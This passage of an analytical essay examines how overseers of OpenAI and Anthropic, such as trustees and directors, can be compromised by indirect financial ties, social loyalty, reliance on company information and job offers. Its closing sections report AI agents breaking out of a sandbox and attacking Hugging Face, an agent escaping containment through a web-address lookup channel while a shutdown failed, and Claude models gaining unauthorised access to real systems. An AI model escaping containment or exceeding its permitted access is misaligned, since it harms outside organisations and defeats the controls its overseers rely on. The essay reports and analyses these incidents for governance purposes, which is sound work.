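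The Foundation might not always qualify as a public charity. A public charity that depends on donations must normally show that a substantial part of its support over a five-year period came from the public. Large dividends from OpenAI would make this harder, because they would count towards the Foundation's total support but not its public support.

The classification also affects how quickly a foundation must give its money away. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. A payout rule would have forced it to find far more cash, probably by selling OpenAI shares.

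## Indirect financial ties of overseers who own no shares

An indirect tie is an overseer's financial link to an AI company through an employer, donor, fund or other business, rather than through shares the overseer owns. The OpenAI Foundation has a direct tie that is easy to see, because its OpenAI shares appear in its tax filing. Anthropic's trustees own no part of Anthropic, and the outside directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 owned no part of OpenAI. But people like these have jobs, savings and business interests elsewhere, some of which may do better when the company does.

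Most people with the experience to supervise a large AI company have a few indirect financial ties, so having one is not evidence of bad faith. Many of these ties are too small or too remote to affect a decision about a model.

### What the trustees earn

Anthropic's trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, Weinberg reported in The Information in August 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter. They are paid for more than an occasional vote, since they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. Their pay is still far more than the roughly $13,000 that directors of Danish industrial foundations earned on average.

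A fixed fee isn't a stake, but trustees presumably lose the fee if they leave the Trust, and their terms last only a year. An extra $300,000 a year might double a professor's income but means little to someone with $50 million in savings. The main safeguard is that the other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide whether a colleague stays. It would be weaker if the managers could raise or cut the fee.

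### Charities that could receive Anthropic shares

Several trustees have led nonprofits while serving. Two still do: Buddy Shah at the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine at the Center for a New American Security. According to Anthropic (2026), Kanika Bahl was chief executive of Evidence Action and Zach Robinson was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism when they left the Trust in January 2026. Their successor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he joined, and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grantmaker.

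Nonprofits need donors, and Anthropic's listing has created many rich ones. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to charity were worth $112 billion at the offer price. About half of the staff take part in a separate donation programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company.

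The value of all these gifts depends on the share price. At the November 23 closing price of $87.64, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares would be worth about $70 billion, and the founders' pledged shares about $118 billion. If a decision to delay a model lowered the price by 5%, charities would stand to receive over $9 billion less.

Little of this money has reached nonprofits yet. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders may have to wait a year. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares until spring. A costly safety decision in the first months of 2027 would therefore come while nonprofits were waiting for the first large gifts.

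For a single charity, the share price may matter less than the donors' goodwill. Suppose a charity spends $200 million a year and expects $10 million of that from donations of Anthropic shares. A 5% fall in the share price would cost it $500,000, or 0.25% of its budget. But if the charity's chief executive were also an Anthropic trustee and helped to remove Dario Amodei, the donors might stop giving, and the charity could lose all $10 million.

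Anthropic's listing document describes the founders' giving pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom, so nobody can yet say whether a trustee's employer will benefit. A charity hoping for a gift has more reason to stay on good terms with the donor than one that already has a binding promise. That doesn't mean a founder would use a gift as pressure, or that a trustee would give in to it.

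The clearest link between Anthropic shares and funding for the trustees' own fields is through Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who formed the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, a spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, Shah's former employer, to $1 billion.

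GiveWell has funded programmes at both Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was a major funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. These grants don't show that money from Anthropic shares reached any of the three. Most of the couple's fortune came from Facebook, and both grantmakers had been supporting this kind of work for years. The nonprofit that holds the Anthropic stake is undisclosed, so outsiders can't trace the money further.

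Anthropic's usual assurance doesn't cover ties of this kind. In its announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic wrote that trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic", but did not mention gifts to their employers or say when a trustee should step aside. A rule on stepping aside would most naturally appear in the trust agreement. In late October, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed, but four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its listing documents, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The public can now check the terms.

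Jason Matheny of RAND left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Paul Christiano left before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. These departures were scrupulous, but the same essay complained that the Trust had lost its two AI safety experts. The people who understand dangerous models best often work for governments, research institutes or grantmakers that deal with AI companies, so a very strict rule on outside ties would exclude many of them.

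### Two charities whose votes belong to the chief executive

Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei the right to vote them. Rijo found the agreements among the 33 exhibits to the company's listing document. Each is an irrevocable proxy, so the charity cannot withdraw that right.

These charities gain if Anthropic's shares rise, but have no say over how Amodei votes their shares. The trustees have votes but no claim on profits. A charity of either kind could employ an overseer, and that would matter to the overseer's independence even though the charity had no influence over the company.

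The extra votes probably make little difference for now, because the founders already control the general vote. They could matter if the founders were deadlocked and their Class F share followed the Class A votes. In that case, Amodei's proxies would count towards the result if the two charities own Class A stock.

The founders can also give away a lot of stock without losing influence. Sataua reports that a founder who keeps just 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing remains a member of the company that votes the Class F share. For a founder who held 240 million shares, 2% is 4.8 million shares, worth about $420 million at the November 23 price. A founder who gave away the rest would have much less money at stake in a safety decision than before, but still more than almost any outside director.

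### Interests in customers, suppliers and partners

Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was an early OpenAI investor, left the company's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in companies that used OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI's board discussed giving Altman equity in 2024, but he received none in the October 2025 restructuring. He had, however, invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Reddit. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

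Having someone without the conflict negotiate the price is a reasonable way to handle a contract. This safeguard is particularly useful when a chief executive has no equity in the AI company. Suppose an executive owns 8% of a supplier and none of the AI company that buys from it. If the AI company overpays by $100 million, the executive's share of the supplier's extra profit is $8 million before tax. An executive who also owned 8% of the AI company would lose about as much on that stake, offsetting the gain. These figures are invented and do not imply that OpenAI overpaid Reddit.

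A payment for Reddit's posts would probably not change if OpenAI held back one model for three months. But a long halt to training could reduce orders for a company that sold OpenAI chips or electricity, and a chief executive who owned part of that supplier could lose money without owning any of OpenAI. Stepping aside from such a safety decision is less practical than it was for the Reddit deal, because an AI company can hardly decide whether to halt its training without its chief executive.

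Other OpenAI directors run businesses that buy AI models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora owns Poe, an app that gives users access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, co-founded Sierra, which sells customer service software that runs partly on OpenAI's models. A delay at OpenAI might make such companies wait longer for a better product.

But customers and shareholders want somewhat different things. Customers gain from low prices, which reduce OpenAI's profits, and can often switch to another supplier if a model is late. Quora's business did not stop D'Angelo from voting to dismiss Altman in 2023, or from holding out for days while OpenAI was at risk of collapse. That is only one case, and OpenAI's customers had alternatives at the time.

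OpenAI's board itself judges whether such interests compromise a director's independence. Directors may know their colleagues' affairs better than a regulator does. However, they have to keep working together, and those with outside interests may not want to set a strict standard.

Anthropic's directors have outside business roles too. Chris Liddell is a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. Commonwealth is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and AI's demand for power could help it find customers. That tie seems too remote to affect a vote on one model.

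Vas Narasimhan's job as head of Novartis could matter more. He also sits on the board of the US drug industry's trade association, as Anthropic disclosed when the Trust appointed him. If Anthropic's board had to decide whether a model should stop answering certain questions in biology, the decision could affect drug companies' research. But Narasimhan's experience would be especially valuable in that discussion. The board could keep most of that benefit by asking him to explain the risks and then leave before the vote, though the seven-member board would then vote without one of the Trust's directors.

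### The directors whom the trustees choose

The ban on equity applies only to the trustees, so they could choose directors who have a stake in Anthropic. According to Rijo, the listing documents cover the directors' pay in an exhibit separate from the trust agreement. Large American companies usually pay outside directors partly in stock, and the ban does not prevent Anthropic from doing the same.

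If the company gave each outside director $300,000 of stock a year, that would be about 3,600 shares at the offer price. If the price did not change, a director who sold none would own about 14,500 shares after four years, worth $1.2 million. A 5% fall in the price would then cost the director $60,000.

Reed Hastings is a billionaire and would barely notice losing $60,000, but an AI safety researcher who joined the board from a university might have most of their savings in the company's shares. Paying every director the same amount of stock would therefore create the largest conflict of interest for the kind of specialist the Trust has been criticised for lacking.

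A director who owns shares can still vote against a release, and the holdings in this example are tiny compared with the founders' 240 million shares each. But the Trust's directors, not its trustees, make the decisions about models, so the trustees' lack of equity can protect those decisions only through their choice of director. A trustee can ask a candidate about shareholdings, or look for someone rich enough or principled enough not to care about them. Once the director is in office, the trustee's lack of shares doesn't reduce the director's loss from a delay.

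### Funds that own Anthropic

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a trustee can acquire a small interest in it without buying its shares directly. Index funds buy shares of every company on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's size. If a fund in a trustee's pension adds Anthropic, the trustee gains slightly when Anthropic's shares rise. A promise to have "no financial stake", read literally, would then require trustees to check every fund they own.

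In most cases the amount would be too small to matter. Many indexes count only shares that the public can trade. Anthropic sold about 5% of the company in the offering, so its weight in those indexes should start well below what a $1.5 trillion company would otherwise have. It is likely to grow as employees and early investors become free to sell.

A trustee with $2 million in a broad fund that had 2% of its money in Anthropic would have a $40,000 interest in the company. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, the trustee would lose $2,000, or 0.1% of the fund investment. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which would have cost the trustee $3,400.

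Even the $2,000 is probably an overestimate. If customers left Anthropic for Google or Microsoft during the delay, the fund would recover some of the loss because it also owns shares in those companies. Like any diversified owner, the trustee could also lose money on other companies if the model caused a disaster.

US ethics rules treat funds in a similar way. Federal officials may ignore the individual stocks inside a diversified mutual fund, whatever the fund is worth, but they may ignore shares they own directly only up to $15,000. The rules are stricter for funds that concentrate on one industry, which makes sense because a technology fund with 20% of its money in Anthropic would give the same trustee an interest of $400,000. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the trustee $20,000, and the fund's other shares might fall for the same reason, for example if investors expected regulators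 to delay all AI companies' models.

Private investment funds can create much larger ties. Altman told the Senate that he owned no equity in OpenAI, but said in a 2024 interview that he had a very small interest through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. An interest that small need not change anyone's behaviour, but it shows how easily a statement about equity can leave out holdings through a fund.

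People who manage such a fund have more to gain. Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected to Anthropic's board before the listing, is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that led one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2023. Venture capital firms typically keep about 20% of their funds' profits. To use invented figures, if a fund made $2 billion on a company and one partner was due a tenth of the firm's share, that partner would stand to receive $40 million without personally owning any shares. Nobody presented Razavi as disinterested, since investors chose her to represent them. But a trustee or outside director with a similar arrangement could truthfully claim to own no stock.

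### When a tie is large enough to matter

One sensible way to assess a tie is by its size relative to what the person or organisation has, how directly a safety decision would affect it, and whether others can find out about it. The table applies these criteria to the invented examples above, assuming a delay lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%.

| Tie | Loss from the delay | Size compared with means | How direct is the link? | Can outsiders see it? |
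| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustee's fee of $300,000 a year | None | Large for some trustees | Weak, unless the vote costs the trustee the seat | Partly, through press reports |
| $2 million in a broad index fund | At most $2,000 | 0.1% of the savings | Weak, because other holdings may offset it | Usually not |
| $2 million in a technology fund | $20,000 | 1% of the savings | Fairly strong | Usually not |
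| Director's stock from four years of service | $60,000 | Trivial for a billionaire, large for an academic | Strong | Yes, listed companies report it |
| Employer expecting $10 million in donated shares | $500,000, borne by the charity | 0.25% of the charity's budget | Strong for the price, uncertain for the donors' goodwill | Only if the charity or donor reports it |

Any measure of a tie's size has to include the most the overseer could lose. The charity's chief executive may be thinking about the whole $10 million, even if $500,000 looks manageable. If the $10 million paid for one programme with 80 staff, losing it would be painful even though it was only 5% of the budget.

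How directly an indirect financial tie bears on an overseer's judgment depends on the decision. A trustee who leads a global health charity has little reason to worry about donations when the board decides whether to add a two-day safety test, but might worry a great deal about a vote to dismiss a founder who was also the charity's largest donor. A general statement that someone is independent doesn't account for this difference, so it is better to reexamine the tie when a major decision comes up.

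Disclosure lets other people judge an overseer's financial tie and gives the overseer a reason to explain a surprising vote, but it doesn't make the tie smaller. Listed companies have to report their directors' pay and shareholdings, but loops pointed out that the Trust does not have to make public filings of its own. An unnamed person told a reporter roughly what trustees earn, which is how the public learned it.

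Charitable gifts can be especially hard to trace. Many of Anthropic's employees may give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let people donate shares now and choose charities later. These funds can pass on money without naming the donor. A charity that doesn't know who gave the money has no reason to please the donor, so anonymity can protect its independence. But a donor can always tell the charity privately, without the public learning of the tie.

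The trustees could remove much of this uncertainty without giving up their jobs. Shah and Fontaine, for example, could publish each year what their organisations received from Anthropic, its founders and, as far as they knew, its employees, along with any large gifts under discussion.

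## How overseers without a stake can still be captured

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. This can happen to someone who owns no shares and whose employer receives no gifts. A published list of gifts would show whether a trustee's employer stood to gain from Anthropic, but not whether the trustee had come to see most questions as Anthropic's managers do.

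### Two accounts of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want because they care about it far more than anyone else does. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars a year. The companies lobby and pay for campaigns, and most customers never hear of the rule. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

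Stigler's politicians got votes and money in return. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described a kind of capture that needs no exchange. He argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know. A bank examiner might accept an argument from a former classmate at a bank that she would have picked apart if a consumer group had made it, without noticing that she was treating the two differently.

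Both accounts fit AI oversight. A delay can cost one company billions of dollars while sparing each member of the public only a small chance of harm, so the overseer will hear from the company rather than the public. Tests of a model's dangers often give mixed results, so the overseer's decision depends a lot on whose interpretation it trusts.

Anthropic's trustees also face uneven legal pressure. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust agreement in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but they did not mention the public. Stockholders could in principle sue trustees for neglecting safety, but they have a much stronger reason to sue over a blocked product.

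### Choosing overseers and keeping them

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose each other. But according to Morley and colleagues, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views.

The trustees consult Anthropic about new trustees, but the company can't veto their choice. Suppose they are choosing between a physicist whom the chief executive would welcome and a researcher who has publicly called on Anthropic to stop training larger models. They are free to pick the researcher, but doing so would annoy people whose cooperation they need. If they avoid causing that annoyance each time a seat opens, the Trust will eventually consist of people the company likes, even though the company never rejected anyone.

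Trustees face a similar temptation when they fill the board seat that needs a second approval. The board's nominating committee can refuse their candidate, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the committee can also object if they try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Trustees who expect the committee to object may propose an uncontroversial candidate.

Because terms last only a year, trustees also need to keep their colleagues' goodwill. A trustee who objects every month may wear them out, and if she knows this, she may save her objections for one major dispute that never happens.

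Two studies of ordinary companies suggest that loyalties of this kind matter. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the largest American companies, such as having attended the same university, served in the military or come from the same region. By the usual financial and family tests, 87% of the boards were independent. Counting social ties as well reduced the share to 62%. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and were quicker to replace them when the company did badly.

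In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied directors' loyalty to whoever was in charge when they were appointed. They measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Directors who had joined under the current chief executive seemed to add little oversight, even if they met the formal test of independence.

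Neither study proves that ties caused the weak oversight. A successful chief executive, for instance, stays long enough to outlast the directors who came before. Decisions about pay and dismissals are also fairly different from a decision about a dangerous model.

The second measure is difficult to apply to Anthropic because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began. Every trustee and director arrived under him, so the measure can't separate the loyal ones from the rest. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors joined after Sam Altman's return in November 2023. They know that nearly the whole staff threatened to leave when an earlier board dismissed him, so even a director who feels no loyalty to him has reason to be cautious.

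### Depending on the company for the facts

An overseer learns about a new model through a long chain of employees. Researchers decide what to test, their managers decide which results to pass on, and somebody summarizes those results for a part-time trustee to read in an evening. The summary can be too reassuring even if nobody lies, because people at each step leave out what they consider minor, and most of them would like the model released.

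Anthropic's trustees have a contractual answer to this problem, which Morley and colleagues describe as a broad power to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The exceptions sound reasonable, but the one for customers might let Anthropic withhold the most useful records in a safety dispute, such as when a customer's engineers find that Claude behaved dangerously inside their systems. The larger problem is that a right to request information helps only people who know what to ask for. Before ChatGPT came out, Helen Toner could presumably have asked OpenAI's managers about any planned launch, but she had no reason to ask about that one.

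The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also gets its evidence secondhand. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but it has to judge work that employees have already interpreted and the chief executive has already approved.

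Outside evaluators can give overseers findings to compare with the company's own account. After disclosing in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on an independent review.

There is good evidence that outsiders do worse when information is hard to get. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied what happened when new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors. Financial performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at those they couldn't. The explanation should also apply to safety, because a director who doesn't understand the business can't tell a good plan from a bad one. AI companies are probably among the harder ones to learn about. Ellen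 Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it's "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little.

### The trustee who joined Anthropic

On January 21, 2026, the Trust announced that it had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, said it needed leaders who understood how AI was affecting competition between nations. Cuéllar said that Anthropic's leaders had shown a genuine commitment to thinking about the effects of their work on society. The announcement said he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

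Cuéllar took over the research centre in July. On August 4, Anthropic announced that he would be its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. The chair of the centre's board called the departure "a surprise to all of us" in a statement quoted in Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). He left both Stanford posts on August 10.

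Anthropic had clear reasons to want Cuéllar. It was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist its technology, and the Trump administration had recently used export controls to restrict its best models. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the company wanted a consensus builder with government experience and AI expertise. Cuéllar had worked in three presidential administrations, sat on California's Supreme Court and co-led a study that informed the state's AI safety law.

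In the company's announcement, Cuéllar said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she couldn't think of anyone better prepared for the job. According to the announcement, he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company, and the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way. Anthropic declined to make him available for an interview with Dastin.

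Neither the announcement nor Dastin's report mentions a waiting period. Kahn dates the vacancy on the Trust to August, so Cuéllar left the Trust at most a few days before Anthropic announced his new job. He had been a trustee for a little over six months. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board committee that the trustees must notify before they choose a new trustee.

The move doesn't show that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic. The trustees' votes are private, and nothing public suggests that he cast one to please a future employer. The Stanford job also counts against a long-term plan, since someone who had been seeking a post at Anthropic since January would have had little reason to start a different one in July. He may have made the move because he liked what he saw of the company up close.

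A trustee can go straight from supervising Anthropic's managers to being one of them. The company's assurance that trustees have no financial stake in it doesn't cover what they might earn there later, and large technology companies usually pay executives partly in shares.

The announcement leaves out when Cuéllar and Anthropic began discussing the job and whether he stayed out of the Trust's business during the talks. Filling a senior post usually takes weeks. If it did here, he was considering an offer from Anthropic when the company disclosed the three security incidents on July 30, a time when a trustee might have needed to ask its managers unwelcome questions.

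His departure also weakened the Trust, which had three of a possible five members until Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic's management now includes someone who knows how the trustees reason and disagree in private, which could help it in a dispute even if he never repeats a confidence.

### Does the prospect of a job make overseers lenient?

Research on regulators who later join industry has produced mixed results. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia et al., 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later left for private law firms generally got stronger results than the other lawyers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had gone easy on companies to please future employers. DeHaan and colleagues think these lawyers were demonstrating their skill, because law firms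 want to hire people who win, but they also found signs of leniency in some subgroups.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. They looked at analysts who left to work for a company they had been rating, and compared their ratings with those from other agencies. They found that before moving, these analysts had been too generous to their future employer but not to the other companies they rated.

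Different job prospects help explain these differing results. A lawyer at the SEC can impress dozens of law firms by being tough, because the firms' clients suffer the consequences and the firms don't. A credit analyst who hopes to work for one particular company has to stay on good terms with it. A trustee's position is closer to the analyst's, because the Trust supervises only Anthropic, and any job there depends on the people it supervises.

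A reputation for independence can still help a trustee's career elsewhere. Paul Christiano went from Anthropic's Trust to a government post and later to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Governments, universities and rival companies' overseers may prefer a former trustee who stood up to managers. So the prospect of a later career could make a trustee stricter or more lenient, depending on where she hopes to go next. A direct move to Anthropic is worrying because it rewards only leniency.

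### Sharing the company's main belief

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and sales. The founders may well be right, since a company with weak models has less influence on how others build AI.

An overseer who accepts that safety depends on the company staying at the frontier will find it hard to stop anything, because every delay would then reduce safety as well as lose money. A delay long enough to fix a serious problem might also be long enough to lose the lead. The overseer can therefore approve one release after another, believing each time that this is the safer choice.

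In Mowshowitz's reading of its listing document, Anthropic presents using AI to build better AI as the core of its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to be industry-wide. If he is right, trustees who asked the company to pause alone would be opposing its stated strategy as well as its short-term profits.

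Kwak's point about status applies here. The people making this argument to the trustees helped invent the technology and have warned about its dangers for years. A diplomat or charity executive needs confidence to tell them they have misjudged the risk.

There is little public evidence of what trustees believe. When Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left the Trust in January 2026, both praised the leadership's commitment to safety, and Robinson was grateful that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". People are polite in farewell statements, and the praise may be deserved. An overseer who had examined the company closely and found it responsible would say much the same as one the company had won over.

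One way to tell whether trustees have been captured would be to ask them, before any dispute, what test result would justify falling six months behind OpenAI. A trustee who could name one accepts the company's premise only up to a limit. Companies sometimes appoint overseers who doubt them, as with Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board.

This kind of belief may be a bigger problem at OpenAI, where most overseers also help run the business. Aprill said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", even though those profits would go to the Foundation, not to them.

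### Why some closeness may be necessary

An obvious objection is that overseers who are distant from a company are useless. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were distant from the company and learned of major decisions late or by accident. Excluding every expert with ties to an AI company, such as Christiano, would leave overseers who had to believe whatever the company told them.

In Adams and Ferreira's model (*A Theory of Friendly Boards*, 2007), a chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. If directors are too strict, the chief executive tells them less, so shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board.

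Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had something similar in mind. Morley and colleagues say they designed the Trust to combine a degree of independence with a close working relationship. The trustees choose Anthropic's directors and also advise its leaders on major decisions. Advisers hear about plans while there is still time to change them.

I find this persuasive about access but less so about friendship. Zico Kolter can observe OpenAI's board whether or not anyone there likes him, and a contract can secure that kind of access. But a nervous engineer won't confide in a trustee because of a contract, and some personal trust is probably necessary for that. Overseers also have to act on what they hear. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the friendly board hears more because it interferes less. That may suit shareholders who want good advice, but it suits the public much less if the board advises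 waiting and the chief executive declines.

An adviser also becomes partly responsible for the plans she advises on. A trustee who helped shape a release plan in March will find it awkward to oppose it in June, because she would have to admit that her own advice was poor.

### Which of these problems a stake would make worse

The main harm of owning shares would be to an overseer's beliefs. The idea that safety requires the company to stay ahead of its competitors is attractive even to an overseer who owns no shares, because it lets her avoid a painful conflict with people she respects. If acting on it would also make her rich, she would have one more reason not to examine it.

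Paying trustees in shares could also give them more to lose if they are not reappointed. A trustee whose shares became hers only after four years of service would lose all of them if she lost her seat after three, while a trustee on a fixed fee would lose only future pay.

Giving overseers shares would leave their social ties and the company's say over appointments about the same. A chief executive can recommend a friend who owns shares as easily as one who doesn't. Shares also wouldn't do much to reduce overseers' dependence on the company for information. They might encourage an overseer to look harder for problems that threatened the company's value, but she would still be reading summaries written by employees. Even the OpenAI Foundation, with its large stake, has to ask OpenAI for the staff and models it needs to check OpenAI's work.

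Unlike the other means of capture, a job offer may become slightly more tempting when trustees are banned from owning shares. A trustee who can't own Anthropic stock while in office can acquire it by leaving to work there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trustee earns $300,000 a year in fees and sees a 10% chance of an executive job with $10 million in stock. That chance is worth $1 million on average, more than three years of fees. Its value depends on whether the managers still want to hire her after she votes to delay a model, and hardly at all on whether that delay lowers the share price by 5%.

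## What the overseers have done when safety and revenue conflicted

A captured overseer looks the same from outside as an independent one who agrees with the company's managers. To tell them apart, we would need to see overseers and managers disagree, for example over a profitable model that managers wanted to release. Since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, no such disagreement has become public at OpenAI or Anthropic.

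Both companies have held models back, and Anthropic has also loosened a promise to do so. The table lists the main decisions.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Overseer's known part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | OpenAI launches its o1 model | OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delays an open-weight model | Altman announced it | None |
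| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Anthropic's board, under the policy's rules | The board had to consult the Trust, whose advice is private |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | None |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI suspends staff access to a long-running model | OpenAI | None |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | OpenAI | None |
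| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | OpenAI | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None |
| Reported November 2026 | Anthropic delays the first stage of a model's training | Anthropic | None |

Where the table gives only a company's name, no public account identifies the person or body that decided. At OpenAI, managers most likely decided, because the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, leaves decisions about safeguards to the company's leaders, with the committee overseeing them.

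### Two pauses in training at OpenAI

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking another AI company, Hugging Face. Thousands of the agents had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing models, and hundreds had joined the attack, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring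 also increased the computing needed for each monitored run by roughly 20%.

The attack was one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI confirmed on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. So the company's existing rules gave managers a reason to slow down, whatever the Foundation thought.

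The second pause followed an escape on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be offline found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one.

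OpenAI did not mention its board, the Foundation or the committee when it explained the August pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke for the company in Fortune (2026). In September Micah Carroll, another employee, announced that the most capable models would stay off until OpenAI had strengthened its systems.

It makes sense for staff to order the first halt, because a committee of part-time directors could not meet quickly enough. Under its August procedures, OpenAI gave its teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm and expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. The committee could, however, check beforehand that the shutdown worked, and it would have had days to decide whether training should restart. OpenAI's conditions for restarting were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run further simulated attacks. It isn't publicly known whether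 the committee had to agree that OpenAI had met them.

While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would give an overseer something definite to approve or reject before a restart.

Neither pause is a clear case of putting safety ahead of revenue. Both delayed future products, but agents that break into other organisations' systems also harm OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation, and further attacks could have led to lawsuits or driven customers away, so even a shareholder who didn't care about harm to outsiders might have supported both pauses.

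### The model OpenAI decided not to release

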